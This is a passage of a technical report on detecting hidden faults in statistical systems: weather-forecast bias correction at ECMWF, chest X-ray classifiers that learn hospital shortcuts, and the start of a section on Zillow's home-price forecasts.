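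A single innovation is not enough for this check, because even a well-tuned filter gives a d²/S above 4 about 5% of the time. If the innovations are independent and normally distributed, the average of n values of d²/S has a standard deviation of √(2/n) around its expected value of 1. With 50 innovations the standard deviation is 0.2, so an average of 4 is almost certainly not due to chance.

The check can also miss a serious fault. If the true forecast variance is 4 and the true sensor variance is 1, but the filter swaps them, S is still 5 and the average is still 1. The table compares the three filters under these true variances. The last column assumes that any error left in the analysis carries over in full to the next forecast.

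| Forecast variance used | Sensor variance used | Gain | Average of d²/S | True analysis variance | Correlation between successive innovations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

In the bottom row, only the autocorrelation reveals the fault, as it did for Google Flu Trends. Dee's *Bias and data assimilation* states the general rule that the innovations of an optimal system are uncorrelated over time. Dee applied this rule to the US national forecasting system's innovations for balloon temperature measurements from January and February 2005. The innovations varied too much over periods longer than 10 days and had a strong daily cycle. Dee suggests that the model may have underestimated the difference between day and night near the ground. Higher up, the likely cause was the sun heating the balloons' sensors.

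Overconfidence is more dangerous when the filter also has a gate, a rule that rejects measurements too far from the forecast. With a gate at three expected standard deviations, the overconfident filter rejects any innovation above 3.35 degrees. The true standard deviation is 2.24 degrees, so the gate rejects about 13% of good measurements instead of 0.3%. The rejected measurements are the ones that would have corrected the forecast most. A similar gate contributed to the loss of the Hitomi satellite, described in a later section.

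### Finding failing instruments

ECMWF also groups innovations by instrument and tracks them over time. *Data alerts*, from NWP SAF, a European programme for satellite data in weather forecasting, lists the statistics that ECMWF checks automatically, including the number of measurements, the average innovation and the size of the bias correction. Each statistic has soft and hard limits. According to *Observational bias correction in data assimilation*, training slides by Bormann, Hersbach and colleagues (2023), the soft limits come from recent statistics and detect sudden changes, while people set the hard limits to detect slow drifts. Soft limits alone would miss slow drift because they move with the recent data.

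One alarm came on 19 April 2013, when the innovations of several channels of the satellite instrument ATMS suddenly became much more variable. Dahoui's *Automatic checking of observations at ECMWF* attributes this to the Moon, which had entered the part of the sky that the instrument uses to calibrate itself. On 3 March 2025, ECMWF stopped using data from an infrared instrument on the NOAA-21 satellite because their quality had deteriorated, and it resumed using them on 26 March.

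Some alarms occur when the instruments are right but the forecast is missing something that really happened. Bormann and colleagues describe an alarm from several infrared channels over the Indian Ocean, caused by a large increase in hydrogen cyanide, a gas that affects radiation at those wavelengths. The shock wave from the volcanic eruption in Tonga caused another alarm on 15 January 2022.

ECMWF reports that false alarms are uncommon but that many alarms need no action, and that telling a data problem from a model problem takes time and expert knowledge. To help with this, the ECMWF Newsletter describes a newer system that uses a neural network to detect unusual statistics and a second program to classify their cause. The second program is trained on events that people have already classified, so it still depends on their judgement.

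### Is the model or the instrument at fault?

The average innovation equals the instrument's average error minus the forecast's average error. An average of +2 degrees can mean that the instrument reads 2 degrees too high, that the forecast is 2 degrees too cold, or some mixture. For satellite data, the calculation that converts the model's atmosphere into expected radiation can also be wrong. Dee concludes that there is no general method for finding the source of the error from the average innovation alone.

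Comparisons can show whether the instrument or the forecast is at fault. Bormann and colleagues give the example of an infrared channel on the NOAA-14 satellite, whose measurements were 2 degrees higher than the forecast implied. The same channel on NOAA-16 showed no such gap against the same forecast, so the fault lay with NOAA-14. Similarly, if one instrument's innovations shift in the same way in two forecasting systems, the instrument is the likely cause.

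The pattern of the errors can also suggest that the model is at fault. Dee describes a study by the ECMWF scientist Tony McNally of a satellite channel that measures the upper stratosphere, more than 30 km up. The average innovations varied by about 3 degrees with the seasons, in opposite directions in the northern and southern hemispheres. There is no obvious reason for an instrument's errors to follow the seasons in this way, but those of a model that handles sunlight or air movement incorrectly might. Independent research data confirmed that the model was the main cause.

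One record can contain several faults. Dee shows a series of differences between the short forecasts and balloon temperatures at a height of about 20 km, averaged over stations south of 25°N. The forecasts came from ERA-40, a project in which ECMWF reanalysed decades of old measurements with a single model. The series has three features with three separate causes:

- A jump of about 1 degree in 1975 and 1976 came from a wrong bias correction of a satellite's data.
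- A rise between 1985 and 1990 came from new balloon equipment in Australia and the Pacific.
- A warming trend in the 1990s came from the forecasts, which had too much tropical rain once the system took in more humidity data.

The standard filter cannot remove such faults because it treats all errors as random. The bias of the analysis is K times the instrument's bias plus (1 − K) times the forecast's bias, where K is the gain. If the gain is 0.8 and the forecast is always 1 degree too warm, the analysis is 0.2 degrees too warm, even with a perfect thermometer. More frequent measurements would reduce this bias, so when a network of instruments becomes denser, the resulting shift in the analysis can look like a change in the climate.

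### Variational bias correction

Satellite data often have biases larger than the signal that forecasters want from them, so a weather centre has to correct the data before using them. Until 2006, ECMWF estimated each correction from about two weeks of past innovations and then kept it fixed until someone decided that it needed an update. As the number of instruments grew, this became unmanageable. ECMWF now uses variational bias correction, which updates the corrections in every cycle. It works in four steps:

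1. A short formula describes the bias of each satellite channel, b = β₀ + β₁p₁ + β₂p₂ + … The p's are known quantities, such as the thickness of a layer of air, which depends on its temperature. The β's are coefficients that the system has to estimate.
2. The coefficients from the previous cycle serve as a first estimate.
3. The system searches for the atmosphere and the coefficients that together fit best. With one variable and one coefficient, it minimises

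 J = (x − x_f)²/P + (β − β_old)²/P_β + (y − x − β)²/R

 where x_f is the forecast, β_old is the old coefficient and P_β is its variance. The first term penalises moving away from the forecast, the second penalises changing the bias correction, and the third penalises any remaining disagreement with the satellite.
4. The new coefficients become the first estimate for the next cycle.

The second term controls how quickly the corrections adapt. Dee's *Variational bias correction of radiance data in the ECMWF system* gives the old coefficient the same weight as a chosen number of new measurements, for example 10,000. If the atmosphere is otherwise well known, the correction for a channel with 10,000 measurements per cycle moves about halfway to its new value in one cycle. With 300 measurements it moves only 3% of the way, so a few local measurements have little effect on a correction that applies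 to the whole globe.

Updating the bias correction automatically works well when an instrument suddenly changes. In one test on old data, the bias of a microwave channel on the NOAA-9 satellite jumped on 1 November 1986 and again on 4 December, possibly because of solar flares. The quality checks first rejected most of the channel's data. The system used the remaining data to adjust the correction, and over the next few days the rejected data gradually returned. The noise in the innovations (the differences between observations and forecasts) was the same as before, which suggests that the channel was still useful. A fixed correction would have kept most of the channel's data out until someone noticed the change.

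### How the model's bias ends up in the correction

Variational bias correction assumes that the forecast is unbiased. If the forecast is biased and there are few other measurements, the system can reduce J just as well by adjusting accurate satellite data towards the forecast.

Suppose the satellite is perfect, but the model drifts back to 1 degree too warm before every cycle. If the assumed error variances are 3 for the forecast (P), 1 for the satellite's bias estimate (P_β) and 1 for the observation noise (R), minimising J assigns 60% of each innovation to the atmosphere, 20% to the satellite's bias and 20% to noise.

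| Cycle | Forecast error | Correction added to satellite | Innovation after correction | Analysis error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | +0.40 |
| 2 | +1.00 | +0.20 | −0.80 | +0.52 |
| 3 | +1.00 | +0.36 | −0.64 | +0.62 |
| 5 | +1.00 | +0.59 | −0.41 | +0.75 |
| 10 | +1.00 | +0.87 | −0.13 | +0.92 |
| 20 | +1.00 | +0.99 | −0.01 | +0.99 |

After 20 cycles, the innovations have almost disappeared, but the forecast is as wrong as before and the analysis error has more than doubled. Someone who looked only at the innovations would wrongly conclude that the system had improved greatly. The correction has absorbed the satellite's evidence of the model's bias, so a monitor that also tracks the size of the corrections can still detect that bias. This is one reason why ECMWF checks the corrections daily.

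Bormann and colleagues show this with real data from the upper stratosphere, where the model's bias made the corrections drift to unrealistic values. They also warn that formulas with too many predictors can fit temporary errors in the forecast and remove the signal that the satellite should provide.

A method called weak-constraint 4D-Var estimates a correction to the model as well as the state of the atmosphere. ECMWF introduced a version for the stratosphere in June 2020. If the measurements are biased, the method can wrongly attribute the instrument's errors to the model. Dee advises that when the source of a known bias is uncertain, correcting neither the model nor the instrument may be safest.

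### Anchor observations

The main remedy is to include some accurate measurements that the system is not allowed to correct, which forecasters call anchor observations. If the system wrongly adjusts a satellite's readings to match a model that is too warm, the analysis moves away from the anchors, which increases the cost function J.

In the example above, suppose an unbiased thermometer with error variance Rₐ measures the same temperature as the satellite. The correction stops changing once the analysis agrees with the corrected satellite data, and by then the analysis depends only on the forecast and the thermometer. The analysis error settles at Rₐ/(P + Rₐ) times the model's bias. With P at 3 and Rₐ at 1, this is 0.25 degrees instead of 1. A thermometer with a variance of 0.1 would reduce it to 0.03, and one with a variance of 10 would leave it at 0.77. If the filter used 0.25 for P instead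 of 3, giving the forecast more weight, even the thermometer with a variance of 1 would leave an error of 0.8 degrees.

In *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction*, Francis, Fowler and colleagues (2023) worked out the general theory and tested it on a simplified atmosphere with 40 variables arranged in a circle. They gave some measurements a bias of 2, left the anchor observations unbiased, and then biased the forecast to see how much of the forecast's bias ended up in the bias correction. They measured this as the average error of the correction divided by its random variation, and treated values above 0.1 as significant.

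In the first experiment, biased instruments and anchors both measured all 40 variables. Francis and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the anchors' errors from 0.1 to 10 and kept that of the biased instruments' errors at 1. The less precise the anchors were, the more of the forecast's bias entered the correction. Because the anchors always had some random error, measuring every variable did not remove the problem entirely.

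In the second experiment, the biased instruments measured every other variable and the anchors measured those in between. The results depended on where the forecast was biased and on how strongly the system assumed forecast errors at neighbouring points to be related:

| Where the forecast was biased | Effect of stronger assumed correlations |
|---|---|
| Only where the biased instruments measured | Correction stayed significantly wrong |
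| Only where the anchors measured | Correction got worse |
| In both places | Correction improved |

Anchors therefore help when the forecast's bias at their locations is similar to its bias where the satellite measures. In the first row, the anchors match the forecast at their locations, so they provide no evidence of a bias elsewhere. In the second row, they detect a real bias, but the assumed correlations spread the correction to places where the forecast was right.

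The third experiment ran for 200 cycles, each representing about 7.5 hours. The model's fault changed the values by only about 0.01 per cycle, but with anchors at every point, the measure for the correction rose to about 0.12 and levelled off after about 90 cycles, or four weeks. A fault too small to notice in one cycle can therefore build up over weeks.

The tests used a toy model with far denser measurements than any real network, so the numbers do not carry over to a weather centre, but the finding about location does suggest where to look for problems. Weather balloons are accurate but mostly launched over land. Radio occultation, which measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites, covers the whole globe but mainly provides temperatures in the upper troposphere and the stratosphere. Francis and colleagues consider humidity in the upper troposphere especially at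 risk, because models have known biases there and balloons measure it only sparsely.

Balloons and radio occultation are also ECMWF's main anchors. Neither is sufficient in the upper stratosphere, so ECMWF (2020) uses one satellite channel, which measures at about 2 hPa, without correction. The channel is biased, but ECMWF assumes that its bias is smaller than the model's. The innovations alone could not have confirmed this. Bormann and colleagues show that using the channel this way stopped the unrealistic drift in the corrections for the upper stratosphere.

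### Teaching a neural network to correct the model

If the increments keep pushing the forecast in the same direction, the model has a systematic fault. Dee found average increments of more than 1 degree in parts of the stratosphere in August 2002. Because an increment is available for every variable at every point on the globe, researchers can train a neural network to predict the next increment from the current state of the atmosphere. They then add a small part of the predicted increment at each step while the weather model runs.

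In *Online model error correction with neural networks*, Farchi, Bocquet and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1.2 million parameters on ECMWF's analyses from 2017 to 2020. It predicted about a quarter of the variation in later increments for temperature and surface pressure, but less than 10% for divergence, which describes air spreading out or coming together. Temperature increments were easier to predict in summer than in winter. The researchers suspect that misplaced weather fronts cause more of the errors in winter, while lasting faults in the model cause more of them in summer.

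The network made temperature errors larger between about 16 and 30 km up. Nearly all its training data came from before June 2020, when ECMWF introduced its own correction for the model's bias at those heights. After that, ECMWF's correction accounted for part of the model's error, so that part no longer appeared in the increments, although the model's faults were much the same.

Farchi and colleagues also found that a good score on past increments does not guarantee better forecasts. They trained one version to predict the next increment and another to predict the current one. The two scored about equally well on past data. In real forecasts for the summer of 2022, the first version reduced the error by 1% to 2% for the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather about 5.5 km up. The second version increased this error.

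They then let the first version keep learning from new measurements within the forecasting cycle. Over three months, this reduced temperature errors in the northern stratosphere by up to 30% compared with the version that had stopped learning. The gain near the ground was smaller, with errors in air temperature two metres above the surface about 1% lower in the northern hemisphere and up to 2% lower in the tropics than with ECMWF's standard method.

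In a follow-up, *Batched NN 4D-Var*, Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains last. They trained a network on increments from 2017 to 2021, continued the training with measurements from 2024, and tested the results on 183 forecasts spread over 2025. Training on increments alone reduced errors by up to about 4%. The gain peaked after one or two days and then faded. The correction required less than 3% more computation.

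Continuing the training in date order reduced forecast errors at first, but made forecasts worse once the network was frozen. With measurement periods of 48 hours, errors at the 500 hPa level initially fell by more than 10% for forecasts up to three days ahead. But each of these forecasts started three hours into a measurement period, so the network had already learned from measurements taken up to 45 hours after the forecast began. When Farchi and colleagues froze the network and tested it on 2025, the forecasts were worse than before the extra training, and longer training made them worse still. The network had adapted to the weather during training instead of learning the model's lasting faults.

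In this run, Farchi and colleagues had already kept the analysis fixed while the network learned, so that errors in the starting state would be less likely to end up in the network's parameters, but this did not prevent the failure. They solved the problem by presenting the measurement periods in random order and averaging the updates from eight periods at a time. The 2025 forecasts then improved as training went on. Random order without averaging gave a similar but much noisier improvement. The winds kept their normal energy, so the improvement did not come from blurring the forecasts, a common way for machine-learning models to reduce their average error.

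The correction is not yet part of ECMWF's regular forecasts. Farchi and colleagues had to switch it off between 30°N and 30°S, where it made forecasts worse. They suspect that the network needs information about humidity, updates more often than every three hours, and information from neighbouring columns of air, since it currently treats each column separately.

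## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

Image classifiers can adapt to the hospital that supplied their training images, much as ECMWF's neural network adapted to the weather of its training period. Researchers showed this with chest X-rays, first for pneumonia in 2018 and then for COVID-19.

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and calculates its prediction from that list. Nobody decides what the numbers measure; training adjusts them until the predictions fit the training data, and a letter stamped in the corner of the image can be as useful as a shadow on the lung. A representation is brittle if the predictions based on it are accurate only while incidental features of the data stay the same. According to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), such features in medical imaging include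 scanning protocols, scanner artefacts and hospital workflows.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of a single one, the use of shortcuts. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 pathology models on images from 34 medical centres, in which several representations grouped the images more strongly by centre than by biology. Such models could be using the centre as a shortcut, but a cue can be present in the data, and even in the representation, without affecting the prediction. To establish a shortcut, researchers have to show that the predictions depend on the cue.

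### Why a low error rate can hide a shortcut

Suppose a marker in the corner of a hospital's X-rays matches the diagnosis 90% of the time, because sicker patients usually go to a particular scanner. Model A uses only the lungs and misdiagnoses 10% of patients, regardless of the marker. Model B uses only the marker.

| Images | Error of model A (lungs) | Error of model B (marker) |
|---|---|---|
| Marker matches the diagnosis (90% of images) | 10% | 0% |
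| Marker contradicts the diagnosis (10% of images) | 10% | 100% |
| All images from this hospital | 10% | 10% |
| A hospital where the marker matches half the time | 10% | 50% |

Researchers usually test a classifier on images held out of its training. If those images come from the same hospital as the training images, both models have a 10% error rate, and a larger test set would not help tell them apart. If the marker matched the diagnosis 99% of the time, model B's error rate would be only 1%, and a team choosing the more accurate model would choose the one that doesn't use the lungs.

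Model B's errors reveal the shortcut only on images where the marker doesn't match the diagnosis. The original hospital may have few such images, and would have none if the two always matched.

### Pneumonia classifiers at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396, and a network of Indiana University hospitals 3,807. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

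They trained one classifier on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They tested all three on patients kept out of training and on the Indiana images, none of which were used to train the pneumonia classifiers. The scores are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUCs). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

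| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai classifiers each did significantly worse at the other hospital than at their own. Their drops at Indiana were not significant, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

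The classifier trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, far above any other score on images from a hospital used in training. But within each hospital, it was no better than a classifier trained at that hospital alone. Most of the apparent gain came from ranking patients at one hospital against patients at the other.

A simplified example shows how. Take 100 images from a hospital where 34% show pneumonia and 100 from a hospital where 1% do. A model that uses only the hospital gives every image from the first a high score and every image from the second a low one. There are 35 images with pneumonia and 165 without, which makes 5,775 pairs:

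- In 34 × 99 = 3,366 pairs, the image with pneumonia comes from the first hospital and the other from the second, so the model ranks them correctly.
- In 34 × 66 + 1 × 99 = 2,343 pairs, both images come from the same hospital, so they tie and count as half.
- In 1 × 66 = 66 pairs, the model ranks them the wrong way round.

The AUC is (3,366 + 1,171.5) / 5,775, or 0.79, without any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues did the same calculation on their real test set and got 0.861. Their AUC was higher because NIH supplied nearly three times as many test images as Mount Sinai, so more of the healthy patients came from the hospital with little pneumonia.

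About three-quarters of the pairs in that test set compare patients from different hospitals. To reach 0.931 overall despite its modest scores within each hospital, the joint classifier must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. A model that ranked patients only by hospital would do about as well on those pairs.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise the hospital, and it identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images correctly. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but cropping out the tokens would not have stopped it from recognising the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

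### Changing only the amount of pneumonia

These results did not prove that the difference in pneumonia rates had caused the shortcut, so Zech and colleagues tested this with five training groups, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied. The third column below shows the AUC that the hospital alone would give, calculated as in the example above.

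| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Classifier's AUC on both hospitals | Classifier's AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the classifier scored about the same at familiar hospitals and at Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the score at familiar hospitals rose, and the score at Indiana was lower in all four unbalanced groups than in the balanced one. The gap between familiar hospitals and Indiana was significant in all four. The Indiana scores are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced group, so how much the score fell there is uncertain.

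Other differences between the hospitals could have lowered the scores at outside hospitals. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used on inpatients. The software that labelled them counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at NIH or Indiana. Some of the errors may therefore reflect a different definition of pneumonia.

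Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the risk either. A network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai was taken in an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the department could serve as a cue for pneumonia, as the hospital did.

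### COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, researchers built many COVID-19 classifiers from whatever images were available online. The positive images often came from one source and the negative images from another, so a classifier could tell them apart by any difference between the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 NIH images from before the pandemic. Their second was meant to be fairer, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, but the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, in a different period.

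| Trained on | AUC on new images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Publications, websites and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so the first classifier lost about half of its advantage over guessing on the other dataset, and the second lost about 60%. Taking both groups of images from one region did not prevent the problem.

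The researchers checked two other explanations. Simpler networks, which might have been less likely to learn shortcuts, did not transfer any better. The diagnosis might also have meant different things in the two datasets, since patients in published images probably had more visible disease than patients who had only tested positive. Counting only Spanish patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 raised the AUC on outside data from 0.70 to 0.74, which left most of the gap.

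*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021. Janizek says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing the network's design had a limited effect, while collecting better data had a very large one.

### Editing the cue

A drop in accuracy at another hospital suggests a shortcut but does not identify it. To find possible shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the prediction. The maps often highlighted the left/right markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs.

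They then tested the markers by swapping them between a COVID-19 image and a negative image, leaving the lungs unchanged. The classifier's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative image. For the positive image, it fell only from 99.995% to about 99%, so the marker was not the sole basis for the prediction.

Any edit could change a classifier's output, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. In either image, at most four of these swaps had a larger effect than swapping the marker. In another experiment, they moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in COVID-19 images. The classifier's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120.

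Editing images creates cases missing from the original data, such as a healthy patient with a marker typical of COVID-19. But it tests only the cues someone thought to edit, and an edit that leaves visible traces can be misleading. Results from single images also do not show how often the marker determines a prediction.

### Breaking errors down by cue and disease

If the cue varies among a hospital's existing patients, researchers can look for a shortcut without editing any images. They sort the test images into four groups, according to whether the disease and the cue are present, and compare the errors. An average over all four can hide poor performance in one group, as it did in the two-group example at the start of the report.

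A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is an example of why the grouping matters. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray is a good sign that someone has already made the diagnosis. As Zech and colleagues point out, a classifier that had learned to detect drains could miss patients arriving at an emergency department, who do not have a drain yet.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network trained on NIH images that scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. When they fitted simple classifiers to the representation of MedCLIP, a newer model trained on medical images and text, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

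A small gap between these two scores is only weak evidence against a shortcut. If every image in a group has a drain, the drain cannot help to rank them, so the score within that group may look normal even if the classifier relies on drains. Comparing patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain with patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung is more informative. A classifier that relies on drains would tend to rank the second group as more likely to have a collapsed lung.

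Pedersen and colleagues found that the MedCLIP classifiers were more confident about healthy lungs when a drain was present, which suggests that the drain affected the classifiers' predictions. But software produced the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and three of the five images the researchers inspected showed a drain despite being labelled as having none. Such errors mix images with and without drains, which can make a real shortcut harder to detect. The researchers also found an X-ray of a skull in PadChest, a collection of chest images.

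### Equal scores, different failures

Models A and B in the example have the same error at the original hospital. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. The training data do not determine which of these models results, so the outcome may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training.

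Across repeated training runs, the COVID-19 classifiers' AUCs varied more on the other dataset than on familiar data. The standard deviation rose from 0.006 to 0.04 for the first classifier and from 0.003 to 0.05 for the second. Scores close to 1 have little room to vary, which explains part of the difference, but a developer who saw only the scores on familiar data would have thought the runs nearly interchangeable.

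Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (November 2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two kinds of network on NIH images to detect 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. The networks' average AUCs on new NIH images were 0.847 and 0.837. On the 12 findings compared across hospitals, the second network raised 2% more flags than the first at NIH, but 41% more at Stanford and 29% more at two hospitals in Hanoi.

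Comparing such models can reveal a problem before anyone has outside data. In the example, models A and B have the same error rate but disagree on 18% of the original hospital's images. A radiologist could examine those images to find out which model was right on each one and what the images have in common. The D3M monitor also relies on disagreement between models. However, comparison won't reveal a shortcut that all the models share, because they will agree on the same wrong answers.

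### Finding high-error groups automatically

Developers can break errors down by group only if someone has recorded the group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have. Hospitals usually record age and sex, but often not whether an image shows a pacemaker. Several recent methods therefore search the images themselves for groups with high error.

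Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, studied a classifier for enlarged hearts. They applied it to 22,281 test images and combined its predictions with a representation of each image from a separate, general-purpose model. They then used a clustering program to sort similar images into 15 groups, and compared these with groups based on recorded facts such as age, sex, race and the direction of the X-ray beam.

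| Measure | Range over recorded groups | Range over discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80–0.94 | 0.61–0.92 |
| Sensitivity (share of enlarged hearts detected) | 0.39–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 |
| AUC | 0.82–0.88 | 0.67–0.89 |

One discovered group was mostly men with a high body mass index. The classifier's accuracy in this group was 0.89, but it detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts. Accuracy was high because few people in the group had the condition. In another group, which contained many images with pacemakers, accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.87 overall.

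The classifier predicted an enlarged heart for nearly everyone in the group with the lowest accuracy, and about 61% had one, so its accuracy there was 0.61. The clustering used the classifier's predictions, so it could have grouped these patients by their positive predictions without finding anything else they shared. The group does show that many positive predictions were wrong, but a hospital could have learned that from the classifier's overall results.

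Bissoto and colleagues could explain many of the groups by comparing them with more than 80 recorded facts about each image. Beam direction and the presence of medical devices were most strongly associated with the groups. Some groups remained unexplained, including two with similar profiles whose sensitivities differed by 24 percentage points. A radiologist would have to look at the images to work out why.

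Real data do not come with a list of the groups on which a model fails, so it is hard to check whether a method has found them. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) planted faults in small chest X-ray classifiers and tried to recover them. For one fault, they trained a classifier to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on images in which tubes and other devices appeared mostly in patients without the condition. Their method then looked for groups of similar images with many errors. The planted cue appeared in 47% of all misclassified images. Among the ten images assigned most strongly to the worst group, it appeared in an average of 57% when the method used only the images, and 64% when it also used recorded information such as the view.

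That is a modest improvement, but the method also compared the radiology reports for wrong and right predictions, and words such as "tube" and "line" consistently stood out, which would give a developer a specific cue to test by editing. The method did better when the planted fault was a shortage of side-view images, finding up to 91%, compared with 30% among all errors, because the records stated the view. When the researchers planted wrong labels instead, using the images alone did no better than looking at all the errors. Each test used only 300 images, 60 of them from the weak group, so larger collections might give clearer results.

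### When another hospital shares the shortcut

One objection to testing at other hospitals is that their images have shortcuts too. If the same cue predicts the disease there, the classifier can pass the test by relying on that cue instead of signs of the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues found evidence that this can happen. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks kept AUCs of about 0.95 or more on the other dataset. If COVID-19 is more common among men, or among patients too ill to stand for a standard X-ray, a classifier could use sex or beam direction as a cue in both datasets. Some of the AUC of 0.76 on outside data may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

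Hospitals everywhere use chest drains and monitoring wires. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that "wiring" was among the concepts a large general-purpose model used most to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. Doctors attach wires to patients they already suspect are ill, so wires could help identify abnormal X-rays at every hospital and still be of little use for finding illness that nobody has noticed.

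Passing outside tests cannot prove that a model uses no shortcuts. Each test only provides evidence that the model doesn't rely on cues that work differently at that site. A hospital with the same scanners, markers and kinds of patients as the original adds little, however many images it supplies. A better choice is a site where a suspected cue is absent or has the opposite relation to the disease, or a group of patients who match the intended use, such as emergency patients without drains. Editing the images also helps because it breaks the link between cue and disease even if no hospital's data does.

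Failing an outside test does not prove that a network relies on a shortcut, either. When Chapagai and colleagues moved the first of their networks from NIH to Stanford, the share of patients with fluid in the lungs that it flagged fell from 42% to less than 1% (one patient in 121). Its AUC for that finding at Stanford was still above 0.82, so it ranked the patients fairly well. The threshold that the researchers had set at NIH was wrong for Stanford's images, and a new one might recover many of the missed cases without retraining. In Hanoi, the average AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because five radiologists had agreed on the labels there, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

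Saliency maps could not replace local outcomes. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether predictions were more likely to be correct when the map concentrated on the chest. Adding this information to the network's confidence never raised the AUC for detecting wrong flags by more than 0.011. In Hanoi it made detection worse for one network, because the relation between the maps and the errors had reversed. DeGrave and colleagues had instead used such maps to choose which parts of the image to edit.

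Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks each designed to detect one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks detected both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply images both with and without the disease, so that a classifier cannot make the diagnosis just by recognising the hospital.

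## Zillow's home-price forecasts and errors seen only on purchased homes

Zillow, a US property website, bought and resold homes between 2018 and 2021. It could compare its price forecasts with resale prices only for the homes it had bought, whereas every image in the tests of chest X-ray classifiers had a diagnosis. Owners decided whether to sell to Zillow, and they were more likely to accept an offer that was too high.

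### How Zillow Offers worked

Zillow Offers made cash offers to homeowners, then renovated and resold the homes it bought, a business known as iBuying. Zillow originally based its offers on an algorithm and the judgement of specialist pricing analysts, according to *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a shareholder lawsuit.

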